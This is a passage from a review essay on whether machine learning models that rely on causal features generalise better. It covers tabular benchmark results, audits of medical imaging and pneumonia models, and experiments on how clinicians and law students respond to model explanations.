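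The equation is correct, but the bracketed terms aren't always zero. Both equal I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | E), the information the features provide about the target minus the information they provide once the environment is known. This difference is positive, for example, when the environment influences the target almost entirely through the features. So the advice to learn environment-specific relations may be good, but it doesn't follow from hidden confounding alone.

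Their evidence that real data contain hidden confounding is also weak. They estimated the four kinds of shift on eight of the TableShift tasks and took values above zero for all of them as a sign of hidden confounding. But the target's relation to the features can also change because the mechanism changes. On seven of the eight tasks, they estimated I(Y; E | X), the shift in the target given all the features, at between 1.88 and 2.13. These estimates can't be right, because a yes-or-no target contains at most 1 bit of information. They got their examples of confounders by asking the language model GPT-4o, which suggested, for instance, state economic policies that affect both household income and who receives food stamps.

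Their accuracy results don't depend on any of this. They trained five methods on Nastl and Hardt's three sets of features and averaged over several tasks. XGBoost combines many decision trees, while Group DRO, IRM (invariant risk minimization) and VREx are designed to cope with new environments. Out-of-domain accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
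| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Every method was more accurate with all features than with the strict causal set, by four to seven points in most cases and by less than three for Group DRO. Compared with the arguably causal set, using all features improved accuracy for only two methods and slightly reduced it for three. These averages come from five random settings per method, not from careful tuning, and an untuned model may handle extra features badly. For Group DRO, using all features lowered accuracy even in the training population, from 80.9% with the causal set to 78.4%. The results confirm that a short list of certain causes predicts poorly, but they don't show a consistent benefit from adding features that experts consider unlikely to be causes.

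XGBoost, the most accurate method, lost 11.3 points of accuracy between populations when it used only the causal features, 8.1 when it used the arguably causal features and 8.2 when it used all features. As in the original study, restricting a model to the most certain causes didn't make its accuracy more stable.

### How different the populations were

In the earlier example with a toxin, a disease and a symptom, predicting from the cause alone worked better only after a large shift. Nastl and Hardt found much the same in simulations that shifted one part of a causal system at a time, by up to ten units. Models that used all features predicted best unless the effect features shifted strongly.

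They also offer a reason why using all the available features may work better under ordinary shifts. Suppose two populations contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with identical features have the same risk in both. Then the best predictor in one population is also the best in the other, no matter which of its features are causes. A flexible model with plenty of data can come close to that predictor, so adding informative features helps in both populations.

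Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, question whether popular benchmarks can detect harmful shortcuts. On many of them, ordinary training gives the best accuracy in the new environment, and models that are more accurate in the old environment are usually more accurate in the new one too, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". According to the 2026 conference version of the paper, this happens because the benchmarks lack harmful shifts in spurious correlations, even though they are meant to measure resistance to such shifts.

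Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs that show most cows on grass and most camels on sand. If the test photographs also show most cows on grass, relying on the background improves the model's score. A model that recognises the animals would have an advantage only on photographs that break or reverse the pattern.

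Averaging can hide such failures. Suppose 80% of the new photographs have the usual backgrounds and 20% have the opposite ones. A model that relies partly on background is right on 98% of the usual photographs and 40% of the others, while a model that uses only the animal's shape is right on 85% of both. The first model appears better because its average is 86.4%, although it fails on most of the unusual photographs. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for such hidden failures. They found groups of test cases, sometimes over half of the test set, in which models with higher accuracy in the old environment had lower accuracy in the new one. Such a search will tend to find some groups by chance, so it matters that these groups were large and that their members had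 something recognisable in common.

Benchmarks that deliberately reverse a correlation give very different results from Nastl and Hardt's tasks. In Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits, colour predicts the label in the training environments, but the relation is reversed in one test environment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports that standard methods stay accurate where the relation holds but do badly where it is reversed. When the experimenters added a training environment with a similar reversal, accuracy in the worst environment came much closer to accuracy in the typical one. Training on one reversal apparently stopped the models from depending on colour.

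Such reversals were rare in earlier benchmarks. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that one satellite image benchmark tests models on images taken several years after the training images, but doesn't reverse the correlations the models learned. Other well-known datasets contain spurious correlations but no new environment.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) varied the strength of a planted correlation in medical data. Methods designed for new environments did significantly better than ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme. In those cases, the ordinary models relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it was reversed. The methods designed for new environments still did much worse than an ordinary model trained on data without the planted correlation.

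These benchmarks show that a harmful shift can be built, but they don't measure how often one occurs in practice. A task with a mild natural shift is a weak test of the minimax theorem, but it may resemble what a hospital or employment agency will face. Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks are not a random sample of real uses either. Someone deciding whether to trust a model has to predict whether the relations between the target and its non-causes will only weaken in one particular new population, or whether some of them will disappear or reverse.

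### Methods that use causal knowledge without discarding features

Causal knowledge can also guide a model without limiting it to a list of causes. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that constructs new features from a table's columns, loosely following an approximate causal graph. The paper tests the system on Folktables, a set of US census data that also supplied several of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. Models trained on California data were tested on Texas and Ohio, and models trained on 2014 data were tested on 2018. CAFE kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its original performance. A rival method that builds features from correlations did worse than the unprocessed columns on two of these three shifts.

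Under artificial shifts, CAFE's performance fell about three to four times less than that of the strongest correlation-based methods. But the experimenters designed those shifts to leave the causal mechanisms unchanged, which is the main assumption behind causal features. The census results are stronger evidence because nobody guaranteed that the assumption held there. However, those results still come from the method's developers, and a model that keeps much of its original performance may still be less accurate than a well-tuned model that uses every column.

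*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) also found that discarding features made predictions worse. Its developers trained a model on patients aged up to 75, using only variables that an algorithm had identified as causes, and it accurately predicted the outcomes of older patients. A version that also received the remaining variables did better, and beat the competing methods in most cases.

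Nastl and Hardt cite work by Nestor and colleagues as possible evidence for causal modelling. Nestor's group trained models on intensive care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its information system in 2008, models that used the raw measurements became much less accurate. Models stayed surprisingly accurate when experts had merged columns measuring the same bodily quantity into one clinical concept, without having to drop any. The experts relied on knowing what each column measures, which helped whether or not the quantity causes death.

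### Restricting a model versus examining one

All the direct comparisons of feature sets limit the features a model can use, which usually lowers its accuracy even before the population changes. But an auditor normally has a finished model, trained on all the available features, and wants to know whether its reliance on known causes is a reason to trust it. Nastl and Hardt's experiment doesn't answer that question, so it doesn't show that an accurate model is less trustworthy when an audit finds that it relies mostly on causes.

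The useful comparison is between models that perform equally well in the original population. Take the system Y = X + noise and Z = cY + noise, with c = 1 in training and every variance as before, and consider these two predictors:

| Predictor | Error at c = 1 | Error at c = 0.5 | Error at c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72X + 0.28Z, mostly the cause | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| 0.28X + 0.72Z, mostly the effect | 0.60 | 1.06 | 2.04 |

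Ordinary testing can't distinguish the two models, but the one that relies more on the cause predicts better when the symptom weakens. In this case, agreement with known causes is evidence of reliability even after testing.

An unmeasured cause can reverse this result. Let Y = X + W + noise, where W is unmeasured, has variance 1 and is independent of X, and keep c at 1. The predictors 0.53X + 0.47Z and 0.13X + 0.87Z both have an error of about 0.79 in training. If the average of W rises by 3, the first predictor's error rises to 3.3 and the second's to only 0.94, because the symptom changes with W and the measured cause does not. An auditor who preferred the model with more weight on the measured cause would choose the one with the larger error after the shift.

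Agreement is therefore evidence that a model is reliable when an auditor expects changes in how the target produces its effects, but it can be evidence against reliability when the danger is that unmeasured causes will shift. The incomplete feature lists in Nastl and Hardt's tasks suggest that data about people often omit causes.

Training a model for accuracy also doesn't reliably make it use causal features. A revised version of *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) compared a standard method for learning short rules with a version that looks for relations that stay the same across environments, using six data sets with Nastl and Hardt's division into old and new populations. When each could use ten features, the standard method found more causal features than random selection would on two of the data sets, and the version designed for stability did so on four. Accurate models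 can differ in how much they rely on causes, and a direct test needs models that differ in this way.

Such a test would require training many unrestricted models, matching them on accuracy in the original population, measuring how much each relies on causes, and checking whether that reliance predicts accuracy in other populations. None of the comparisons above includes such a test. The thousands of models that Nastl and Hardt trained on all features would be a natural starting point, though the result would still depend on whether their lists of causes are right.

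## Audits of medical models

Audits of medical models have traced some failures to features that doctors would reject. In one case, though, a model departed from accepted medical knowledge and improved on it. A model can also fully agree with medical knowledge and still harm patients, because doctors act on its predictions.

Doctors diagnose mostly from effect features, such as the clouded lungs that COVID-19 causes or the dark colour of a melanoma. Auditors therefore apply a looser standard than the three tests of causal agreement. They check whether a model relies on what the disease does to the body or on how the image was taken, selected or processed.

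### COVID-19 models that relied on shortcuts

In 2020, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and about 112,000 negative X-rays from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, as the make of the scanner did in the lung cancer example.

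They also assembled a second data set from one region of Spain, where they expected fewer such differences. Networks trained on either data set did well on new images from the same set but much worse on images from the other. Those trained on the first set lost half their predictive performance on the second.

This loss doesn't prove that the networks used shortcuts. Images chosen for publication may show clearer signs of disease than ordinary ones, so the networks could have learned real signs that were missing from many of the Spanish images. To check this, the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The loss remained, and simpler models had the same problem.

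Attribution maps highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the markers that show which side of the patient is which. Because such maps can mislead, the researchers also edited individual images and measured how the network's output changed:

| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Give a positive image the marker from a negative one | −5.63 | divided by about 280 |
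| Give a negative image the marker from a positive one | +13.85 | multiplied by about 1 million |
| Move the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners | +6.57 | multiplied by about 710 |

For comparison, the researchers made each kind of edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. At most four of the random patches changed the output more than the real edit did. The networks therefore depended on markers and on the patient's position, although these examples don't show the average size of the effect.

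The networks may also have used real signs of disease. The researchers trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive and vice versa. It changed how cloudy the lungs were, but also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the images. The original networks usually gave the altered images the opposite classification.

Testing at another hospital doesn't reliably expose shortcuts, because some shortcuts work in both places. For example, networks trained to recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray remained accurate on the other data set. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both places, a network can use sex to improve its predictions without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is partly an inference, because they measured the half that disappeared on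 the other data set but showed only that some of the remaining half could have come from shortcuts.

The way the data were combined also rules out the common remedy of training a network to ignore where an image came from. If all positive images come from one source and all negative images from another, removing all information about the source also removes all information about the disease.

A model can rely on a shortcut even when a map of the pixels that influenced its prediction highlights the right part of the image. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021) describes a network by Bassi and Attux that relied on areas radiologists had identified as potentially important, although further tests found bias from the data. Disease and image contrast can both alter the same pixels in the lungs, so a map can't show which one the model used. *Counterfactual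 Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026) warns that confirmation bias can lead people who use such maps to overestimate how well a model performs.

### Skin-lesion classifiers that mixed good and bad features

Maps of important pixels are even less useful for skin lesions, because colour and texture occupy the same place. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) instead used altered images to audit how five classifiers tell melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and one imitated the winner of a 2020 competition.

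For each classifier, the researchers trained networks to redraw an image of a lesion in two versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. The training discouraged changes that didn't affect the classifier's output. Two dermatologists, working independently and without knowing which version was which, recorded every difference they could see and judged which version looked more like melanoma. Altogether, they examined thousands of images.

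The most common difference was how dark the lesion was. All five classifiers used this feature, and they generally rated darker lesions as more dangerous, as a dermatologist would. The exception was ModelDerm on images taken through a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin. ModelDerm is an academic classifier trained only on ordinary photographs. A model can therefore use a recognised sign in the right direction on one type of image but not on another.

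Three of the classifiers also used irregular networks of pigment, another sign that dermatologists look for. But the classifiers relied on potentially undesirable features, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the image. The audit gives only a rough idea of how much each feature mattered, because a subtle change in an image can have a large effect on the output, and the dermatologists could record only what they noticed.

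Judging whether a feature is undesirable can also be hard. In one example, the version of the image that an app classified as malignant had more brown spots on the surrounding skin. Such spots can result from sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, so they may be a proxy for a real cause. Colour balance depends on the camera and the lighting, so relying on it is harder to defend.

None of the classifiers performed satisfactorily on a third set of images, the only one known not to overlap with any of their training data. Their reliance on undesirable features may have contributed, but DeGrave and colleagues note that this set also included rare diseases and a wide range of skin tones. The competition-style classifier was the most accurate on ordinary photographs, although it hadn't been trained on any and wasn't one of the three that used pigment networks. Five classifiers are too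 few to show whether those that rely more on recognised signs are more reliable.

### A knee-pain model that improved on the accepted grading

An audit can also go wrong because doctors' knowledge is incomplete. Radiologists use the Kellgren–Lawrence scale to grade knee osteoarthritis on X-rays from 0 to 4. Its developers worked with white British patients in the 1950s. The grade is only loosely related to pain. *Absence of pain in subjects with advanced radiographic knee osteoarthritis* (2020) reports that among people with the worst grade, 5.9% had no knee pain in an American study, compared with 23.5% and 31.2% in two Korean studies.

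Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays radiologists gave the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may add to their pain, or the grade may miss damage inside the knee. To distinguish these explanations, researchers trained a network on X-rays from 2,877 patients in the same American study, mainly to predict the pain patients reported rather than the radiologists' grade.

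They then tested the network on 1,295 other patients. They compared pain between groups before and after adjusting for severity, measured either by the grade or by the network's prediction. The table shows the gaps in points on a 100-point pain scale:

| Groups compared | No adjustment | Adjusted for the grade | Adjusted for the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
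| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's prediction accounted for 43%. This suggests that the grade misses some of the damage that causes pain. An auditor who accepted only the features behind the established grade would have rejected the improvement.

However, X-rays may contain information about a patient's race. If the network's prediction partly reflected race, adjusting for the prediction would shrink the gap without explaining anything about knees. The prediction tracked pain within racial groups, so it didn't reflect race alone, but this doesn't show how much of the 43% came from information about race.

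Retraining the network without any Black patients was a stronger check, because it could not then learn directly that they report more pain. The retrained network still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did, or about a fifth of the gap. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade. The difference could come from these networks learning to detect types of damage that are more common in Black patients, or traces of race.

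The network didn't discard medical knowledge. During training, it also had to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, by minimising

(pain − predicted pain)² + λ × Σ (recorded feature − predicted feature)²

where λ sets how much the recorded features matter. The researchers couldn't determine which features of the knee the finished network used. Since damage to the knee can cause pain, it may have found causes that were missing from the accepted list, but this remains unproven.

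The network was also a weak predictor of an individual patient's pain, explaining 16% of the variation compared with 10% for the grade. If doctors used it instead of the grade to identify candidates for knee surgery, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify would rise from 11% to 22%. But the study didn't test whether those patients would benefit from surgery, and predicting pain accurately doesn't establish that an operation would relieve it.

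### A pneumonia model that gave asthma the wrong sign

When a model helps decide treatment, past treatment can distort what it learns. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. One system in the project learned the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

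The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. The model therefore used a medically relevant feature, but in the wrong direction if we read its output as the effect of asthma. The birthweight paradox has a similar reversal.

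Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die under current care, but 20% would die if doctors treated them at home. For patients without asthma, suppose the risk is 10% either way. A model trained on past records can correctly estimate the first of these quantities for asthmatic patients, but deciding whether to admit them requires the second:

P(death | asthma, current care) = 5%

P(death | asthma, treatment at home) = 20%

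An insurer that wants to predict deaths under current care can use the 5% estimate, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely stay at home would send away the patients who most need intensive care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, likewise describes the original model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment.

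The records contain little information about the 20%, because few asthmatic patients stayed at home. Doctors couldn't ethically withhold care to find out. Repairing the model therefore requires knowledge from outside the data. The repair can also make the model look worse, because predicting 20% for asthmatic patients is less accurate on past records than predicting 5%.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one data set, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see this and change the weight. They could have corrected for asthma in the neural networks too, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns they didn't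 know about. Since the researchers never used the neural networks on patients, the harm the networks would have done is a well-founded prediction, not an observed result.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, along with a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. Anyone can inspect a curve and redraw or remove it.

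The curves again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care. In a talk summarized in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the speaker says that the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned the pattern for chest pain as well. Nobody noticed at the time because the system that revealed the asthma problem had no rule about chest pain.

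Recognised medical measurements can also contain information about doctors' decisions. The model predicted a lower risk for patients without a result for blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function, probably because doctors didn't order the test for patients who looked healthy. If the hospital started testing everyone, this information would disappear. An auditor who saw only the test's name on a list of important features would probably approve it.

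Deleting the asthma column might not solve the problem either, because the columns for wheezing and chronic lung disease partly reveal who has asthma. Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading the curves as causal effects, because adding or removing one feature and retraining the model can change the curves for the others. Experts can spot a suspicious curve, but they need to find out why it has that shape before they can correct it.

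### Accurate predictions that harm patients

If a hospital had used the original pneumonia model to decide whom to admit, later records would have exposed the mistake, because asthmatic patients it rated low risk would have died at home. But van Amsterdam and colleagues found that a model can stay accurate after deployment while harming patients, because decisions based on its predictions help make those predictions come true.

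Suppose half of a hospital's patients are frail. With intensive treatment, 40% of frail patients and 10% of the others die. A model correctly predicts these risks from frailty alone. The doctors then decide that treating patients with a predicted risk of 40% is futile, and without treatment, 60% of the frail patients die:

| | Before the model guides treatment | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among frail patients | 40% | 60% |
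| Deaths among other patients | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths overall | 25% | 35% |
| AUC of the model | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The AUC rises because it measures how well a model ranks patients who die above patients who survive, and withholding treatment makes the two groups more different. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

This model passes all three tests of causal agreement, since it relies only on frailty and estimates the risks correctly. But doctors can't tell from the causes of death how much a treatment would help. They drew the wrong conclusion from the model's predictions because the frail patients, who had the highest risk, also benefited most from treatment.

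A calibration check, which compares predicted risks with actual death rates, would reveal a change, because the model still predicts a 40% risk for frail patients when 60% are dying. If the hospital then retrained the model on the new records, the model would predict 60% and make treatment look even less worthwhile.

A model can stay well calibrated after deployment without helping patients. If the predicted risks matched the death rates before deployment and still match them afterwards, patients at each level of predicted risk are dying as often as before. Unless something else has changed, the model hasn't affected their survival. To find out whether the model helps, a hospital could randomly choose which wards use it and compare death rates between wards with and without it.

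### How common these problems are

Case reports can't show how common each of these patterns is, because researchers don't choose models at random. DeGrave and colleagues studied COVID-19 models after noticing how their developers had combined data. The audit of skin-lesion classifiers left out some other well-known models because their developers declined to share them. Studies of models with obvious problems may also be more likely to be published.

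*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a systematic review from a year after the start of the pandemic, which found a lack of COVID-19 imaging models fit for clinical use. It names shortcuts as a major reason, and notes that they also occur in models for other diseases and that more data doesn't necessarily help.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes tests of data sets instead of finished models. The researchers used networks designed to detect particular shortcuts and checked whether those networks could distinguish positive cases from negative ones. In COVIDx, an open data set assembled by computer scientists, differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis. The researchers found no such shortcuts in three data sets curated by medical professionals. This suggests that careful data collection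 helps, but four data sets are too few to show how often shortcuts occur, and passing these tests doesn't rule out other shortcuts, such as markers or the patient's position.

The asthma and knee-pain cases provide even less evidence about frequency, so when an auditor finds that a model relies on an unfamiliar feature, these cases can't show whether the feature is more likely to be a shortcut or a real cause that doctors have missed.

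## Studies of how people judge models that look causally right

Most people who use a model never audit it. They often see an explanation with its output and compare that explanation with what they already know. In experiments, people trusted a biased model far more when its explanation left out the features they objected to, and convincing reasons led doctors to accept wrong diagnoses. Experts have also caught faults by comparing a model's reasons with their own knowledge, mainly when they could read them directly.

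### Trust, reliance and correct decisions

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Trust is the expectation that a model will help, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is how much the model changes a person's decisions. People rely on a model appropriately if they follow it when it is better than they are and ignore it when it is worse.

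Neither trust nor reliance guarantees correct decisions. For yes-or-no questions, users' accuracy is

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

where a is the share of cases in which the model is right, r the share of its correct advice that users accept, and w the share of its wrong advice that they accept. Suppose an explanation makes users 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice. If the model is right 70% of the time, their accuracy rises by 4 points. If it is right 40% of the time, their accuracy falls by 2. In both cases, users are no better at telling good advice from bad, which would require r to rise more than w.

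### A biased model with acceptable reasons

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. All the students had at least some familiarity with bail decisions. They objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the wanted features. They showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

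| What the students saw | Race and gender shown | Jail and court history shown | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 9.1% |
| First explanation | yes | yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | no | no | 70% |
| Third explanation | no | yes | 88% |

Each explanation agreed with the model's predictions on at least 97% of test cases. The students had read a warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal.

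Most of the difference came from leaving out race and gender. When they were left out, showing the wanted features raised trust from 70% to 88%, but each group had only about ten students, so this is a difference of one or two people. When race and gender were visible, the wanted features made almost no difference. These students apparently cared more about whether the model avoided race and gender than whether it used the wanted features.

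The experiment shows that people can trust a model they would reject if they saw how it worked. It doesn't test whether people trust more reliable models more, because the model was equally accurate in all four groups. The students may also have objected to race and gender for legal or moral reasons, whatever they believed about causes. Only one of six other students trusted the same model when they could explore several explanations of it, but six people are too few to show how much exploring helps.

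### A biased model with visibly wrong reasons

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which explanations revealed a model's fault. According to The Hospitalist, their randomised study included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

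In one study, 457 clinicians each assessed two patients without help and six with predictions from a model. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Heatmaps showed 226 of the clinicians which image regions the model had used, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, outside the lungs. Jabbour and her colleagues expected participants to notice and stop relying on the model. Without a model, participants were right 73% of the time, and their accuracy changed as follows:

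| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Healthcare Dive reports that the small benefit of the heatmaps with the biased models was not statistically significant. Even with the heatmaps, clinicians did about nine points worse than they had alone, mainly because they diagnosed conditions that patients didn't have.

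The study took place online with clinicians who were younger than average, and other clinicians might have understood the heatmaps better. But it measured decisions, whereas Lakkaraju and Bastani measured only stated trust.

The law students may have reacted more strongly because they could read the word "race", while the clinicians had to work out from a coloured patch over the bones that the model was estimating age. The students were also asked to judge the model, while the clinicians were asked to diagnose a patient. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered.

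### Looking for planted faults

Adebayo and colleagues followed their tests of attribution methods with a study of 200 users, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants judged models that classified dog breeds, some of which relied on a planted signal. One group received a warning about possible signals of this kind and the other did not. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

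| Explanation | No warning: sound / faulty model | Warning: sound / faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Map of important pixels | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| None | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the concept scores were the only explanations that led participants to reject the faulty models conclusively, and that they did so only when participants had been given a warning. These scores measure how much a model depends on features someone has chosen to test, so they can't expose a planted stripe unless someone thinks to test for stripes.

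Even without a warning, people who saw pixel maps or concept scores rated the faulty models a point lower than the sound ones, while people without explanations rated both the same. The explanations seem to have created some doubt, but the faulty models' median rating of 3 would not keep them out of use.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

A model can also give medically sound reasons for a wrong answer. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to assess 80 chest X-rays each, with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. The advice came with a heatmap, a written explanation, both or neither. Three radiologists had rated how medically correct each explanation was, which is separate from whether it described the model's actual reasoning.

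Written explanations made participants rely too much on the model, and adding a heatmap reduced this overreliance. In one case, the model wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanations misled participants into agreeing. When the model's advice was correct, poor explanations reduced participants' accuracy.

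Participants apparently treated a good explanation as evidence for the diagnosis. Like favourable attributions, a good explanation is weak evidence if it accompanies wrong advice almost as often as correct advice. Kayser and colleagues' model wrote each explanation to fit the finding it had already predicted, which probably made its wrong advice more convincing.

Newer work suggests the problem also affects language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two 2026 studies in which people often found a language model's explanations persuasive even when its answers were wrong. People's own knowledge offers some protection. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), participants who judged answers from what they already knew lowered their trust in wrong answers much more than those who relied on the explanations.

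### When users already have an opinion

Prior knowledge can also lead people to trust a model because it agrees with them. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis before seeing a recommendation from a mock AI system. They rated the recommendation as more trustworthy, and accepted it more often, when it matched their diagnosis. Relying on agreement in this way helps if their diagnosis is right, but makes it harder to notice a mistake that they and the system share.

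When the user and the model disagree, confident users are less likely to change their minds. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence reduced the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) could distinguish correct advice from wrong advice somewhat, but not well. They accepted about half of the correct advice that contradicted their first answer and about a third of the wrong advice.

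People don't always treat a flawed explanation as a warning. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which most participants who saw a correct decision with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two before doubting the decision.

Some clinicians ask explicitly for models that reason as they do. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, HIV clinicians told interviewers that a system would earn their trust by demonstrating agreement with clinical reasoning. But a model that reasons differently may still be more accurate than the clinician. Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of foetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with explanations that compared parts of each image with parts of training images:

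| Who made the estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| Clinicians with the model's estimates | 15.7 days |
| Clinicians with estimates and explanations | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The explanations had no significant effect on average error, trust or reliance, but they slightly increased the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates. The clinicians would have done better on average by accepting the model's estimates. When they had explanations, they ignored a better estimate from the model more than twice as often as they followed a worse one.

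Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations reduced some participants' trust because they didn't match how those participants estimate age by eye. If so, the mismatch was a poor guide to reliability. However, the study was small, and the participants had no training in estimating age in this way.

### Which results have held

Older research found that explanations can make people feel better about a model without improving their decisions, and this has mostly held. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that explanations increased stated trust whether they were rules, pictures or text. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, explanations increased participants' confidence but not their accuracy, which was 49.8% before the explanations and 48.8% after. Participants had been told that the AI system was right about 76% of the time. *Which explainable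 AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of medical imaging studies, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding heatmaps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

One possible reason is that people read the explanation instead of checking the answer. Users of a nurse-scheduling system in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) liked its explanations, but with them they accepted its recommendations no more often and were no more confident in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that their attention moved from the schedule to the explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people with more trust in a fact-checking system tended to use its explanations more and the underlying evidence less, though both correlations were fairly weak.

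*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) quotes an earlier study in which people handled a model's wrong predictions best under the conditions they trusted least.

Explanations have a less consistent effect on trust. In the preliminary study *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), explanations did not increase trust when the plans being compared were equally correct. A systematic review cited in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* found mixed effects on clinicians' trust, which could fall if an explanation was confusing or poorly suited to the task.

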